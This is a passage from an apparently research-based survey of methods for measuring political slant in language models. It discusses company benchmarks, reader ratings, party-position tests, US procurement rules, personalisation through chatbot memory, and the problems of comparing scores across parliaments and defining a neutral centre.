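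OpenAI also wrote the reference answers it used to check the grader, basing them on its own published rules for model behaviour. The score therefore measures how far an answer departs from OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Even the reference answers do not score zero, so their average score would be a better neutral point.

Using GPT-5 to grade its own output is another possible weakness. Dalerci and colleagues found no sign that graders favoured their own model family in the MÖVE benchmark, but they were not testing for political bias.

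OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is hard to interpret. If one response in 1,000 answered a politically slanted question, a rate of 0.01 percent overall would mean bias in 10 percent of those answers.

### Letting readers judge

For *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked 10,007 Americans to judge their slant. Respondents saw the answers in pairs, without the models' names, and made 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford's business school, where Hall works, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of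 the 30 questions.

Unlike Anthropic's published scores, these ratings show the direction of slant, and they come from the kind of people who use the products. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers rated them as less slanted. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

Readers can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Westwood and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people in both parties saw a slant and the topics mostly involve trade-offs between values. They still caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers might use. A reader may also miss what an answer leaves out, especially on an unfamiliar subject.

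People's ratings of model slant roughly fit Anthropic's results. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Anthropic's grader also placed Gemini above GPT-5. This is only weak evidence of convergent validity, because the dashboard came out in May 2025, before GPT-5, and the match covers just two companies.

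### Knowing what German parties think

Dalerci and colleagues chose not to score models' own political positions in MÖVE, their German public-sector benchmark, because earlier studies had found that a model's apparent leaning depends on the prompt. They also wanted to avoid asking the model to act as a voter, since that prompt could introduce a bias.

In their test, the model must instead say whether a given party agreed with a proposition, disagreed or did neither. The questions come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, and cover the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The correct answers are the 4,788 recorded positions of 64 parties. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini did best, with 67.1 percent correct. The small European models had a median of 31.2 percent, slightly below the 33.3 percent expected from choosing among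 the three answers at random.

Dalerci and colleagues report one accuracy figure per model for all parties combined, so the results do not show whether models describe some parties more accurately than others. A model could be accurate about the Christian Democrats but not the far right, or about large parties but not tiny ones. The researchers could check this with the same data by breaking the scores down by party, as others have done for the European Parliament.

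MÖVE's other political test covers eight values from the German constitution, including human dignity, equality and freedom. The researchers chose the constitution because changing it takes a two-thirds majority, whereas parties often change their positions. They asked each model for a statement about each value for a political talk show, using five framings and ten attempts per framing. A second model labelled each text as for the value (2 points), neutral (1) or against it (0), and the researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. If seven texts are for a value, two neutral and one against, the score is 16 / 20 = 0.8.

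No model's responses were clearly against the values on average. But a high score means one-sided approval, which OpenAI's test could penalise, and a balanced discussion of the limits of freedom scores about 0.5. Dalerci and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not rank quality, and that high ones may come from a general tendency to write positively.

The score also depends heavily on the grader. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.964 with the language model as grader. With a smaller classifier trained on parties' comments in the Wahl-O-Mat, it scored 0.588, which is close to neutral.

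### What US agencies must require

Since July 2025, US federal agencies have had to consider political neutrality when they buy language models. President Trump's executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), sets two conditions, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

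The order does not name a test or set a score. It told the Office of Management and Budget, which issues instructions to federal agencies, to let vendors meet the neutrality condition by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which the office's director issued in December, requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the rules.

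An agency may also ask for the results and methods of a vendor's own bias tests. The memo gives prompt pairs on political topics only as an example, so presumably Anthropic or OpenAI could submit the tests described above, and a vendor with several results could choose which to emphasise.

Even a good test of outputs could not show whether a vendor had followed the rule about intention. The tuned Llama model's survey answers moved towards the Democrats, which could have happened without anyone at Meta intending it. The order also appears to allow a deliberate slant that the vendor discloses, if users can readily see it.

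The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has been writing a standard contract clause for AI. Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a March draft that would have let the government test a model for bias at any time without revealing its test methods, and end the contract if the model failed. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a June revision required written notice, a chance to fix the problem and enough information to understand the government's decision.

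In August, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups asked the agency to drop the neutrality requirement. They objected that the draft let the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance but did not explain how to measure terms such as "objectivity". The agency adopted some of the public's comments and issued its policy at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The new contract language took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Also in October, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials its own guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

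### What a record of real disputes adds

The table compares these tests with the votes on motions.

| Test | Who chose the questions | Who or what judges the answers | Whose disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | the company | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mainly American |
| OpenAI | the company | GPT-5 thinking | American |
| Westwood and colleagues | researchers, with some suggestions from respondents | American readers | American |
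| Dalerci and colleagues, party positions | Federal Agency for Civic Education | the parties' recorded answers | German |
| Motions | members of parliament | the parties' recorded votes | Dutch, Norwegian or Spanish |

In the first two tests, the company that sells the model also chooses the questions and supplies the grader. Anthropic published its material, which lets others check these choices but does not make them independent. Anthropic also gives every pair equal weight, and acknowledges that a better test might give more weight to the issues that matter most to the public. A legislative record could supply both the disputes and a rough measure of how much attention each gets, although parties influence the agenda.

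The record also contains the arguments each side actually makes. Anthropic wants Claude to describe a viewpoint in terms its supporters would recognise, but the main grader in Anthropic's test is Claude itself. Researchers could ask a model to argue for and against a motion, then check how many of the main arguments from the debate appear in its answers. This test would require knowing which side each speaker took, but not where any party sits on an ideological scale.

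Such a check might also reveal positions that a pair of prompts leaves out. For example, a model asked to argue against the carbon levy might mention only its cost to business, and omit the position of the member of the European Parliament who criticised the levy as too weak and voted against it. The answer could still be as long and well supported as the case in favour, so a grader would pass the pair even though one group of opponents was missing. This could happen often in a parliament with 15 parties.

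### Answers that depend on who asks

The company tests and the votes on motions don't account for a chatbot's memory of its user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports an audit of 160 Americans' own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

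Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which ones had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers subtracted this variation. For example, if two answers under the same setting differ by 0.5 points on average, and answers with and without memory differ by 0.6, the effect of memory is 0.1 points.

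The real effect was also about 0.1 points, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come mostly from what the answers emphasised.

These figures are preliminary and come from a small group of volunteers. The evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence for the direction of the shift (p < 0.05). The average effect is tiny, but individual answers can change much more. For example, one Michigan Democrat got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

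A fixed benchmark would miss personalised slant, even if it were large, because it normally sends its questions without any user history. Averaging over real users would not help either, because a leftward shift for Democrats and an equal rightward shift for Republicans would cancel out. OpenAI's charged questions reveal a user's political side only through their wording. To test for personalised slant, researchers could ask the same neutral questions from accounts with different conversation histories and report the results separately for each party's supporters.

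## Whether scores can be compared between parliaments

Suppose a benchmark places a model two points left of centre in the Norwegian, Spanish and US legislatures. These scores describe the same leaning only if a point represents the same difference in policy in all three, the centre is in the same place, "left" refers to the same disputes, and votes reflect the parties' views on those disputes to about the same degree. Using the same formula in every country does not guarantee any of these conditions.

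### One model in two parliaments

The table shows two invented parliaments, North and South, with two parties each. All four parties and one model vote on the same five proposals.

| Proposal | North's left party | North's right party | Model | South's left party | South's right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals for poor children | for | for | for | for | for |
| Public health insurance for everyone | for | for | for | for | against |
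| Top income tax rate of 50 percent | for | for | for | for | against |
| Rent freeze in all cities | for | against | against | against | against |
| State ownership of large banks | for | against | against | against | against |
| Agreement with the model | 60% | 100% | | 100% | 60% |

Suppose a model votes exactly like the right-wing party in one parliament, North, and the left-wing party in another, South. Experts using a common scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) place North's parties at 1 and 5 and South's at 5 and 9. This puts the model at 5, which is two points right of the midpoint between North's parties and two points left of the midpoint between South's.

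This is harder to notice in real records, because parliaments mostly vote on issues their own parties disagree about. No proposal in the table divides both parliaments. A researcher would find that the model always sided with the right if they saw only the votes that divided North, and always with the left if they saw only those that divided South.

Agreement rates also depend on the number of parties. If two parties oppose each other on every vote, a model that agrees with the first 60 percent of the time must agree with the second 40 percent of the time. In a parliament with 15 parties, a model can agree with each of a dozen parties 60 percent of the time.

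### Votes for and against the government

Votes may also say more about who governs than about left and right. Hix and Noury (2016), in *Government-opposition or left-right?*, compared roll-call votes in 16 legislatures. They ran a separate regression for each of about 11,000 votes:

Vote_i = α + β × LR_i + γ × GO_i + ε_i

Here LR_i is the expert left-right score of member i's party, and GO_i is 1 if the party is in government and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β shows whether left and right voted differently after controlling for government status, and γ shows whether government and opposition voted differently after controlling for ideology. The table gives the share of votes in which each coefficient was statistically significant.

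| Legislature | Type of government | Left-right | Government status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1994–97 | one-party majority | 60% | 90% |
| Belgium, 2003–07 | majority coalition | 2% | 73% |
| Poland, 1993–97 | majority coalition | 42% | 49% |
| Czech Republic, 1998–2002 | minority | 70% | 39% |
| Czech Republic, 2002–06 | majority coalition | 56% | 81% |
| European Parliament, 2004–09 | separate executive | 52% | 35% |

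Government status mattered more often than left-right position almost everywhere. The exact figures are less certain, because tests like these produce significant results too easily when there are only a few parties. When Hix and Noury corrected for errors in the expert scores, the left-right figure for Belgium rose from 2 to 45 percent and the two Polish figures became equal. They left out the United States, Australia and New Zealand, where ideology and government status coincided almost perfectly.

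The Czech Republic offers the cleanest comparison, because the country and its main parties stayed the same. Until 2002 the Social Democrats governed without a majority and had to find partners for each bill. They then formed a majority coalition with the Christian Democrats and the liberals, and on the map of votes these two parties moved from the centre-right to the Social Democrats' side. A model that supported the Social Democrats' bills would probably have agreed with the Christian Democrats much more often in the second term, even though the model had not changed.

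Hix and Noury's results suggest that votes follow the left-right divide more closely under minority governments, which Norway had for most of 2018 to 2024. But GPT-4o mini's agreement rates on Norwegian motions separated parties that had governed from those that had not.

A change of government offers a way to test whether being in government affects a party's score. In Norway, a Labour-led government replaced a Conservative-led one in October 2021, so a researcher could score the same model separately on motions from before and after the change. If the model seemed further from Labour and closer to the Conservatives after the change, government status would be the likely cause.

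### Dissent that leaves no trace

A member's vote may not reflect their own opinion. Hix and Noury explain that leaders in parliamentary systems can offer ministerial posts and threaten an early election, so members may back bills they dislike. They cite a study of 19 systems by the political scientist John Carey, who found that governing parties were on average 17 percent more cohesive in parliamentary systems than in presidential ones.

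In the US Congress, a researcher can place a model between two Democrats who vote differently. Parties in Norway's parliament mostly vote as blocs, so a researcher there can only measure how close the model is to Labour as a whole. If a third of Labour's members privately agreed with the model against their leaders, the votes would not show it.

Speeches could reveal such disagreements, but in many parliaments party leaders decide who speaks. In later work comparing Germany and Britain, Proksch and Slapin argued that leaders control access to the floor more tightly where voters choose mainly between parties, because public rebellion damages the party's reputation. Where members depend on a personal following, leaders have more reason to let them speak. A party's speeches would then come mostly from loyal members in one country and partly from rebels in the other. Differences between a model's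 scores in the two countries would therefore reflect their speaking rules as well as the model's politics.

Some divisions also have little to do with left and right. Hix and Noury calculated the share of errors that a map of the votes avoids, compared with assuming that everyone votes with the majority. For the US House of Representatives, a one-dimensional map avoided 66 percent of the errors and a two-dimensional map avoided 69 percent. For the Israeli parliament, the figures were 54 and 74 percent.

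In Israel, the second dimension seemed to cover several issues, including the conflict between religious and secular parties. In Belgium, it partly separated Dutch-speaking from French-speaking parties. A single left-right score would therefore leave out more of a model's voting behaviour in Israel than in the United States.

### Fictional parties as a common yardstick

Expert ratings are also hard to compare between countries. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), specialists on Sweden rate only Swedish parties, and a party they consider centrist might seem left-wing to specialists on Britain. To detect such differences, the survey uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional parties that experts in every country rate.

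In *The European Common Space* (2014), Bakker, Jolly and colleagues illustrate the idea with an earlier survey that asked people how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents. Both groups also rated several hypothetical people, and these ratings showed that they used the answer scale differently. After the researchers corrected for this difference, the Mexican respondents' level of say was well above that of the Chinese respondents.

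The 2010 wave of CHES described three fictional parties to experts. Party B wanted steeply progressive taxes, redistribution and active regulation of markets. Party A valued a social safety net but preferred spending cuts to new taxes, and party C wanted small government and privatisation. 89 percent of experts ranked the parties in the intended order from left to right, which was B, A, C. Greek experts on average placed A and C at the same point, so Bakker and colleagues dropped Greece from the analysis.

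They then estimated how each expert used the scale:

a_i + b_i × z_ij = z_j + u_ij

In this equation, z_ij is expert i's rating of party j, z_j is the party's position on the common scale, and u_ij is random error. The term a_i shifts an expert's ratings left or right, and b_i stretches or compresses them. Suppose a Swedish expert rates the three fictional parties at 1, 6 and 8, while a British expert rates them at 2, 7 and 9. The British expert's ratings are one point higher, so a British party that this expert rates at 5 has the same position on the common scale as a Swedish party that the Swedish expert rates at 4.

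The correction made little difference to the order of parties within most of the 14 countries. Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022) repeated the exercise in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, using the 2014 wave, which also had vignettes for GAL-TAN and European integration. For 249 parties, the original and corrected scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. European integration needed the most correction and GAL-TAN the least, although the researchers had expected GAL-TAN to need the most because its content varies between countries.

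*A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* extended the test of the economic scale to Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. It found a correlation of 0.992, with some meaningful deviations. Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, tried another way to connect American and European scores, asking specialists on European politics living in the United States to rate parties on both sides of the Atlantic. The results were encouraging.

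A correlation of 0.992 allows for small differences in how countries use the scale. If party positions had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and these differences caused all of the mismatch, a typical country's scores would be off by about 0.3 points. That error could reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it could not produce a gap of two points.

Ordinary citizens' ratings may also be comparable, at least between some countries. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* found fairly small differences between Western European countries when the survey defined left and right in terms of policies. This matters for studies that ask readers in several countries to judge a chatbot's slant.

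Placing the model on the same scale as the parties is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the experts' ratings of parties, because no expert has rated the model. Benchmarks such as Chen and colleagues' infer its position from votes, separately in each parliament, so anything that distorts those votes also distorts the model's score.

### The same proposals for everyone

To compare a model's votes across parliaments, researchers need something that appears in all of them, called a bridge. Political scientists already use shared votes to put members of the US Senate and House of Representatives on one scale. Researchers could similarly put the same proposals to models and to parties in several countries.

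In the North and South example, the shared proposals solve the problem because a researcher can pool the votes into one order. North's left party is at one end, South's right party is at the other, and the model is in the middle, beside North's right party and South's left party. The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish benchmarks use separate sets of motions, so a researcher cannot pool their results this way.

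A model could itself be used to link scores from different parliaments, because it can vote in all of them. But this assumes that the model applies the same standards in each parliament, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. The assumption may not hold, since some models in the Swiss experiment changed their answers with the language of the prompt.

Shared proposals also need careful wording. A top tax rate of 50 percent is an increase in a country where the current rate is 40 percent and a cut where it is 55 percent. A party might support it in the first country for the same reason its sister party opposes it in the second. Asking what the rate should be, instead of whether to change it, would avoid this problem.

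Parties from every EU country vote on the same proposals in the European Parliament, so researchers could use those votes to place a model relative to both Spanish and Dutch parties. However, the votes don't cover Norwegian or Swiss parties, and they partly reflect disputes over European integration. Some researchers have instead treated membership of the same European group as a sign that two national parties hold similar views, but Bakker and colleagues object in *The European Common Space* that parties in one group can differ considerably.

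### Voting advice in Japan

An experiment in Japan shows how much a model's apparent leaning can depend on the local parties and issues. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models to recommend one of 11 parties in the February 2026 lower house election. They made 36,300 requests in Japanese during the last week of the campaign and told the models to search the web. Each request described an invented voter's gender and place of residence, and most added a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues.

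When the voter expressed no opinion, the five models showed no shared leftward lean. Three recommended the governing conservatives, the Liberal Democratic Party, in 41 to 50 percent of cases, and the other two refused to answer more than half the time. But when the voter expressed a left-leaning opinion, all five often recommended the Japanese Communist Party. Opposition to changing Japan's pacifist constitution raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The party holds about 0.9 percent of seats in the lower house, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay about the experiment.

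The parties' policies do not explain why the models recommended the Communists. Each left-leaning position the Communists held had the support of at least one other party, most often the Social Democrats. On China, the Social Democrats supported closer ties, while the Communists had told a newspaper that they neither supported nor opposed them. Yet a voter who wanted better relations with China was 60 percentage points more likely to get a Communist recommendation from GPT-5 Mini, and 42 points more likely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. This preference hardly changed the other three models' recommendations.

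Political labels for opinions may not apply in every country. Miyazaki and Hall classed support for cutting Japan's consumption tax on food as left-leaning, but the Communists, the right-wing populist Sanseito and the Conservative Party all want to cut the consumption tax permanently or abolish it. In another country, researchers might class a tax cut as right-wing. Support for the food tax cut changed the chance of a Communist recommendation by no more than 7 points in either direction.

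Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could reach. The Communist Party's website is free to read and includes its newspaper, *Akahata*, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the most common type of source in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Models sometimes labelled party websites as news media, though Miyazaki and Hall accept that this is not clearly a mistake for *Akahata*.

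This explanation does not fully account for Miyazaki and Hall's own results. Both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast relied most often on national newspapers, yet they reacted most strongly to opposition to constitutional change. Miyazaki and Hall also tested newer models in March 2026, with and without web search. The table shows how much a left-leaning opinion raised the chance of a Communist recommendation.

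| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

Switching off web search made little difference for these models, but it substantially weakened the effect in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so live sources probably matter for some models. The others may have learned the association in training, possibly from the same party website. A researcher could test the role of live sources by blocking that website or by giving the models equally long summaries of every party's programme.

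If open websites influence the advice, the direction of the effect will vary between countries. Elsewhere, a right-wing party with a large free archive could benefit in the same way. When posts from the social network X were added to Grok's search, the left-wing party Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 points. This result also might not hold abroad, and Miyazaki and Hall contrast it with the American narrative that content on X leans right.

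### Laws that models may not understand

A model's score in a country can also reflect the model's knowledge of that country's politics. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the official statement of reasons for each. Another language model then scored how close each result was to the real statement, on a scale from 1 to 5.

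Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Proposals that carried out EU directives or changed procedures were the easiest, averaging 4.53. One of the hardest, a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution, averaged 3.93. For proposals like this, the models tended to give plausible general arguments instead of the actual reasons.

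Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local context is a greater risk for legislators than a stable ideological bias. Their experiment can't support that ranking, because it did not measure ideological bias or compare parties. The scores are also rough, because the grading model never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer answers higher scores.

Still, a model that does not understand why a proposal is controversial may approve it because it sounds reasonable. If this happens more often with Romanian proposals than with American ones, the Romanian score will depend more on the model's general habits and less on its politics.

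The study covers only Romania, so it does not show whether models have learned less about Romanian politics than about other countries' politics. EU directives would allow a fair comparison because every member state has to put them into national law. Researchers could ask models to explain the Romanian, Spanish and Dutch laws that carry out the same directive. If the explanations of the Romanian laws were consistently worse, the models would probably have learned less about Romania.

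### Parliaments without free competition

All these methods need parties that can disagree in public. Hix and Noury mention that Russia's recorded votes are too lopsided for ideology scaling. In the legislatures they studied, they dropped every vote in which the losing side had less than 10 percent, because such votes hardly distinguish members from each other.

In a parliament where everyone always votes yes, Chen and colleagues' method would give every vote a weight of zero, leaving no scale on which to place a model. A researcher could still calculate an agreement rate, but it would equal the share of proposals that the model supported. A model that approved everything would match the ruling party perfectly, as would a member who voted as instructed.

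The error is harder to spot when an authoritarian government permits several parties that disagree to some extent. Suppose the permitted parties stand at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), while two banned parties would stand at 2 and 3. A model at 5 is two points left of the average permitted party. If the banned parties were included, the average would be 5.2, and the model would be only 0.2 points left of it.

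The range of parties in a legislature can change quickly. In 2021 China's government introduced stricter vetting of candidates for Hong Kong's legislature, and the pro-democracy parties disappeared from it. Researchers who used votes from before and after the change would be comparing the same model with very different sets of politicians.

Researchers could add the programmes of banned or exiled parties, or survey citizens where people can answer safely. But without a free election, they would have to decide themselves which parties to include and how much weight to give each.

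## Whether the middle of the party spectrum is neutral

A benchmark that calls a model left-wing or right-wing needs a neutral point, and many researchers use the middle of the existing parties. Groseclose and Milyo (2005) faced the same choice in *A Measure of Media Bias*, where they used congressional speeches to score 20 news outlets and had to decide which score was neutral.

### A centre for the American press

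Groseclose and Milyo started from a list of 200 think tanks and policy groups. They counted how often members of Congress cited each group in speeches between 1993 and 2002, and how often news outlets cited it in their stories. They left out citations that criticised a group or gave it an ideological label. Each legislator already had a score from about 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), based on the votes that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, uses to grade Congress. They gave each outlet the score of a legislator who would cite the same groups in the same proportions.

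With only two groups, the method comes down to

log(citations of group 1 / citations of group 2) = a + b × score

Suppose the speeches give a = −2 and b = 0.05. A legislator with a score of 40 then cites the two groups equally often, and one with a score of 54 cites group 1 twice as often as group 2. A newspaper that also cites group 1 twice as often gets a score of 54, and nobody has to judge the politics of a think tank to assign that score.

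Groseclose and Milyo took the centre to be the position of the average American voter. They estimated it from the mean scores of the House and Senate between 1995 and 1999, after weighting senators by their states' populations and adding imaginary members for Washington, D.C., which has no voting members. The estimate was 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets scored to the left of it. The *New York Times* scored 73.7, about the same as the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman, and Fox News' *Special Report* scored 39.7. All but one outlet fell between the average Republican (16.1) and the average Democrat (84.3).

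Other definitions give quite different centres. The median score was 58.2 in the Senate and 40.6 in the House, although the same country elected both. If the House median were the centre, *Special Report* would be almost perfectly neutral. The general finding depends less on the choice of centre, since 15 of the 20 outlets are to the left of even the Senate median.

Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, objects to the method's assumption that reporters and legislators cite think tanks for the same reasons. Reporters often want an expert, so if more of the recognised experts work at liberal groups, outlets will look liberal even when their reporters have no political preference. Outlets would also look more liberal if a conservative group focused on persuading legislators, because Congress would cite it more than the press did.

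Groseclose and Milyo anticipated the point about experts. When they controlled for signs of scholarly quality, such as staff with the title of "fellow", the average score changed by less than three points. Nyhan replies that some conservative think tanks copied these outward signs without the scholarship. Groseclose and Milyo also note that three of the four debate moderators in the 2004 presidential campaign came from the three outlets they had ranked as most centrist. Both campaigns had accepted these moderators, which suggests their centre was at least plausible.

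The scores also depend on the period. Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, reanalysed the same data in four-year windows and found that the outlets' positions were not stable. The scores also don't clearly match those that Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated from partisan phrases. Nyhan reports a correlation of 0.36 for the six outlets in both studies, but it rises to 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal* and falls to −0.90 without the *Washington Times* instead. Six outlets are therefore too few to show whether the two measures agree.

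### Why parties are a reasonable reference

Parties still have advantages as a reference. Voters chose them, so researchers don't have to decide which views count. Parties also take sides on current disputes, which a fixed questionnaire can miss. Anyone can check the legislative record, and AI companies did not write it.

The last advantage is getting weaker. Delaryd (2026) reports in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* that a Chalmers University of Technology study found AI-written text in nearly one in ten motions, or about 300, in the Swedish parliament's latest parliamentary year. No politician disclosed it. A model that votes on such a motion may be judging text it wrote. But the parties still decide their own votes, and researchers can check their results against motions from before ChatGPT's release.

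### Four parties and three middles

Even with perfect data, "the middle of the parties" can mean several things. The table shows an invented parliament of 101 seats, with party positions on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). It also shows the effect of adding a new party at 10 that wins either 1 seat or 25.

| | Position | Seats at first | New party wins 1 seat | New party wins 25 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
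| Left | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Centre-left | 4 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| Centre-right | 6 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 8 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| New party | 10 | | 1 | 25 |
| **Plain mean** | | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| **Seat-weighted mean** | | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| **Median seat** | | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The plain mean counts every party equally. The seat-weighted mean multiplies each party's position by its number of seats and divides the total by all 101 seats, which at first gives (2 × 20 + 4 × 35 + 6 × 30 + 8 × 16) / 101 = 4.8. The median seat belongs to the 51st of the 101 members, ordered from left to right.

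In the first parliament, a model at 5 is exactly neutral by the plain mean, slightly to the right by the seat-weighted mean, and a full point to the right of the median seat. After the new party wins 25 seats, the same model is about a point to the left by all three measures, though its answers have not changed. The plain mean is the least robust of the three, because a party with one seat shifts it as far as a party with 25.

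### Objections to the middle

Groseclose and Milyo's centre also shifted. It would have been 54.0 for 1975 to 1994, and it was 50.1 after the Republican gains in the 1994 elections. With the older figure, *Special Report* drops from fifth to fifteenth most centrist. Nyhan notes that an outlet would have to change whom it cites after every major congressional election to stay "unbiased".

Defenders of using the middle as a reference can argue that it should move as voters change their minds, because a fixed point would preserve the opinions of an earlier year. This argument holds when voters have moved, but sometimes party leaders move first. According to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish Social Democrats have moved to the right on crime and defence. A model whose answers on prison sentences stayed the same would now seem further left relative to the parties. Researchers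 can limit the problem by dating their reference point and reporting scores under more than one definition of the middle.

A middle based on seats also ignores people whose party has none. If the Left party in the first parliament fell just short of an electoral threshold and lost its 20 seats, the median seat among the remaining members would move from 4 to 6, though hardly any voters had changed their minds. Weighting parties by votes would avoid this, and small parties' positions are often available, as in the German voting advice data behind MÖVE. But views that no party holds would still be missing, and filling such gaps takes guesswork. Groseclose and Milyo, for example, gave hypothetical members for Washington, D.C. the most liberal score found in each chamber each year.

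Parties can also be a poor guide to what their own voters think. Puglisi and Snyder (2015), in *The Balanced US Press*, compared newspapers directly with voters, using state ballot propositions on which newspapers had made endorsements. When a newspaper backs the side that most voters reject, it has placed itself to the left or right of the median voter. Their index is

(conservative disagreements − liberal disagreements) / all disagreements

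Puglisi and Snyder found that newspapers were, on average, almost exactly at the position of their state's median voter, and closer to it than most parties and interest groups were. This contrasts with Groseclose and Milyo's result, but besides using a different reference point, Puglisi and Snyder studied a larger and less prominent set of newspapers, and their main measure covers editorials instead of news.

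The average also hid differences between subjects. Newspapers were to the left of voters on many social issues, such as gay marriage, and to the right on many economic ones, such as the minimum wage. A newspaper that was to the left of voters on five social issues and to the right on five economic ones would score zero, though few readers would call it neutral on either subject.

Switzerland's referendums would allow the same test for language models, but a model that had memorised the results would look perfectly balanced. The best argument for continuing to compare models with parties is that most countries hold too few referendums for this test, while parties' positions on thousands of questions are on record. Parties also have to combine their positions into a programme, whereas a voter can support both lower taxes and higher spending in separate answers.

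On factual questions, the middle position can be wrong. If one party claims that a scheme will cost nothing, another claims that it will cost 10 billion, and the true figure is 9 billion, a model that answers 5 billion is misleading people. Groseclose and Milyo acknowledge a version of this problem in a hypothetical case where most of the facts favour free trade but liberals and moderates in Congress believe otherwise. By their definition, an unbiased journalist would then have to report more facts against free trade than for it. They stress that they are measuring something like taste, which has no bearing on accuracy, and suggest that journalists should perhaps aim for a fair selection of the facts first.

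Researchers can reduce the problem by using the middle of the party spectrum as the neutral point only for questions about what ought to be done, and scoring factual claims separately. Rozado similarly recommends that models prioritize factual accuracy and stay neutral on most lawful questions of value. But many motions mix facts and values. For example, whether someone supports abolishing a target for transport emissions depends partly on what they believe the target achieves.

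Finally, a centrist position is also a political view. Someone who wants a moderate tax rate disagrees with those who want it much higher or lower, and has no special claim to neutrality. The best counterargument comes from voting theory. If legislators prefer whatever is closer to their own position, the median legislator's position beats any alternative in a head-to-head vote. In the first parliament, a proposal at 4 would defeat one at 5 by 55 votes to 46. So if a model had to pick one answer for everybody, the median would be easy to defend. But unlike a parliament, a chatbot usually doesn't have to settle on one tax rate. It can describe several options and let the user choose.

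### Five Swedish chatbots in the middle

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers had six models write about 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro. The team combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt came in three versions: one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. This produced about 148,000 texts.

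Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the texts from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against), with 0 for balanced or unclear texts. A model's position on a proposal is the average label of its texts over the neutral prompts. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts at +2, 1 at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2, for an average of (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) / 74 = −0.46.

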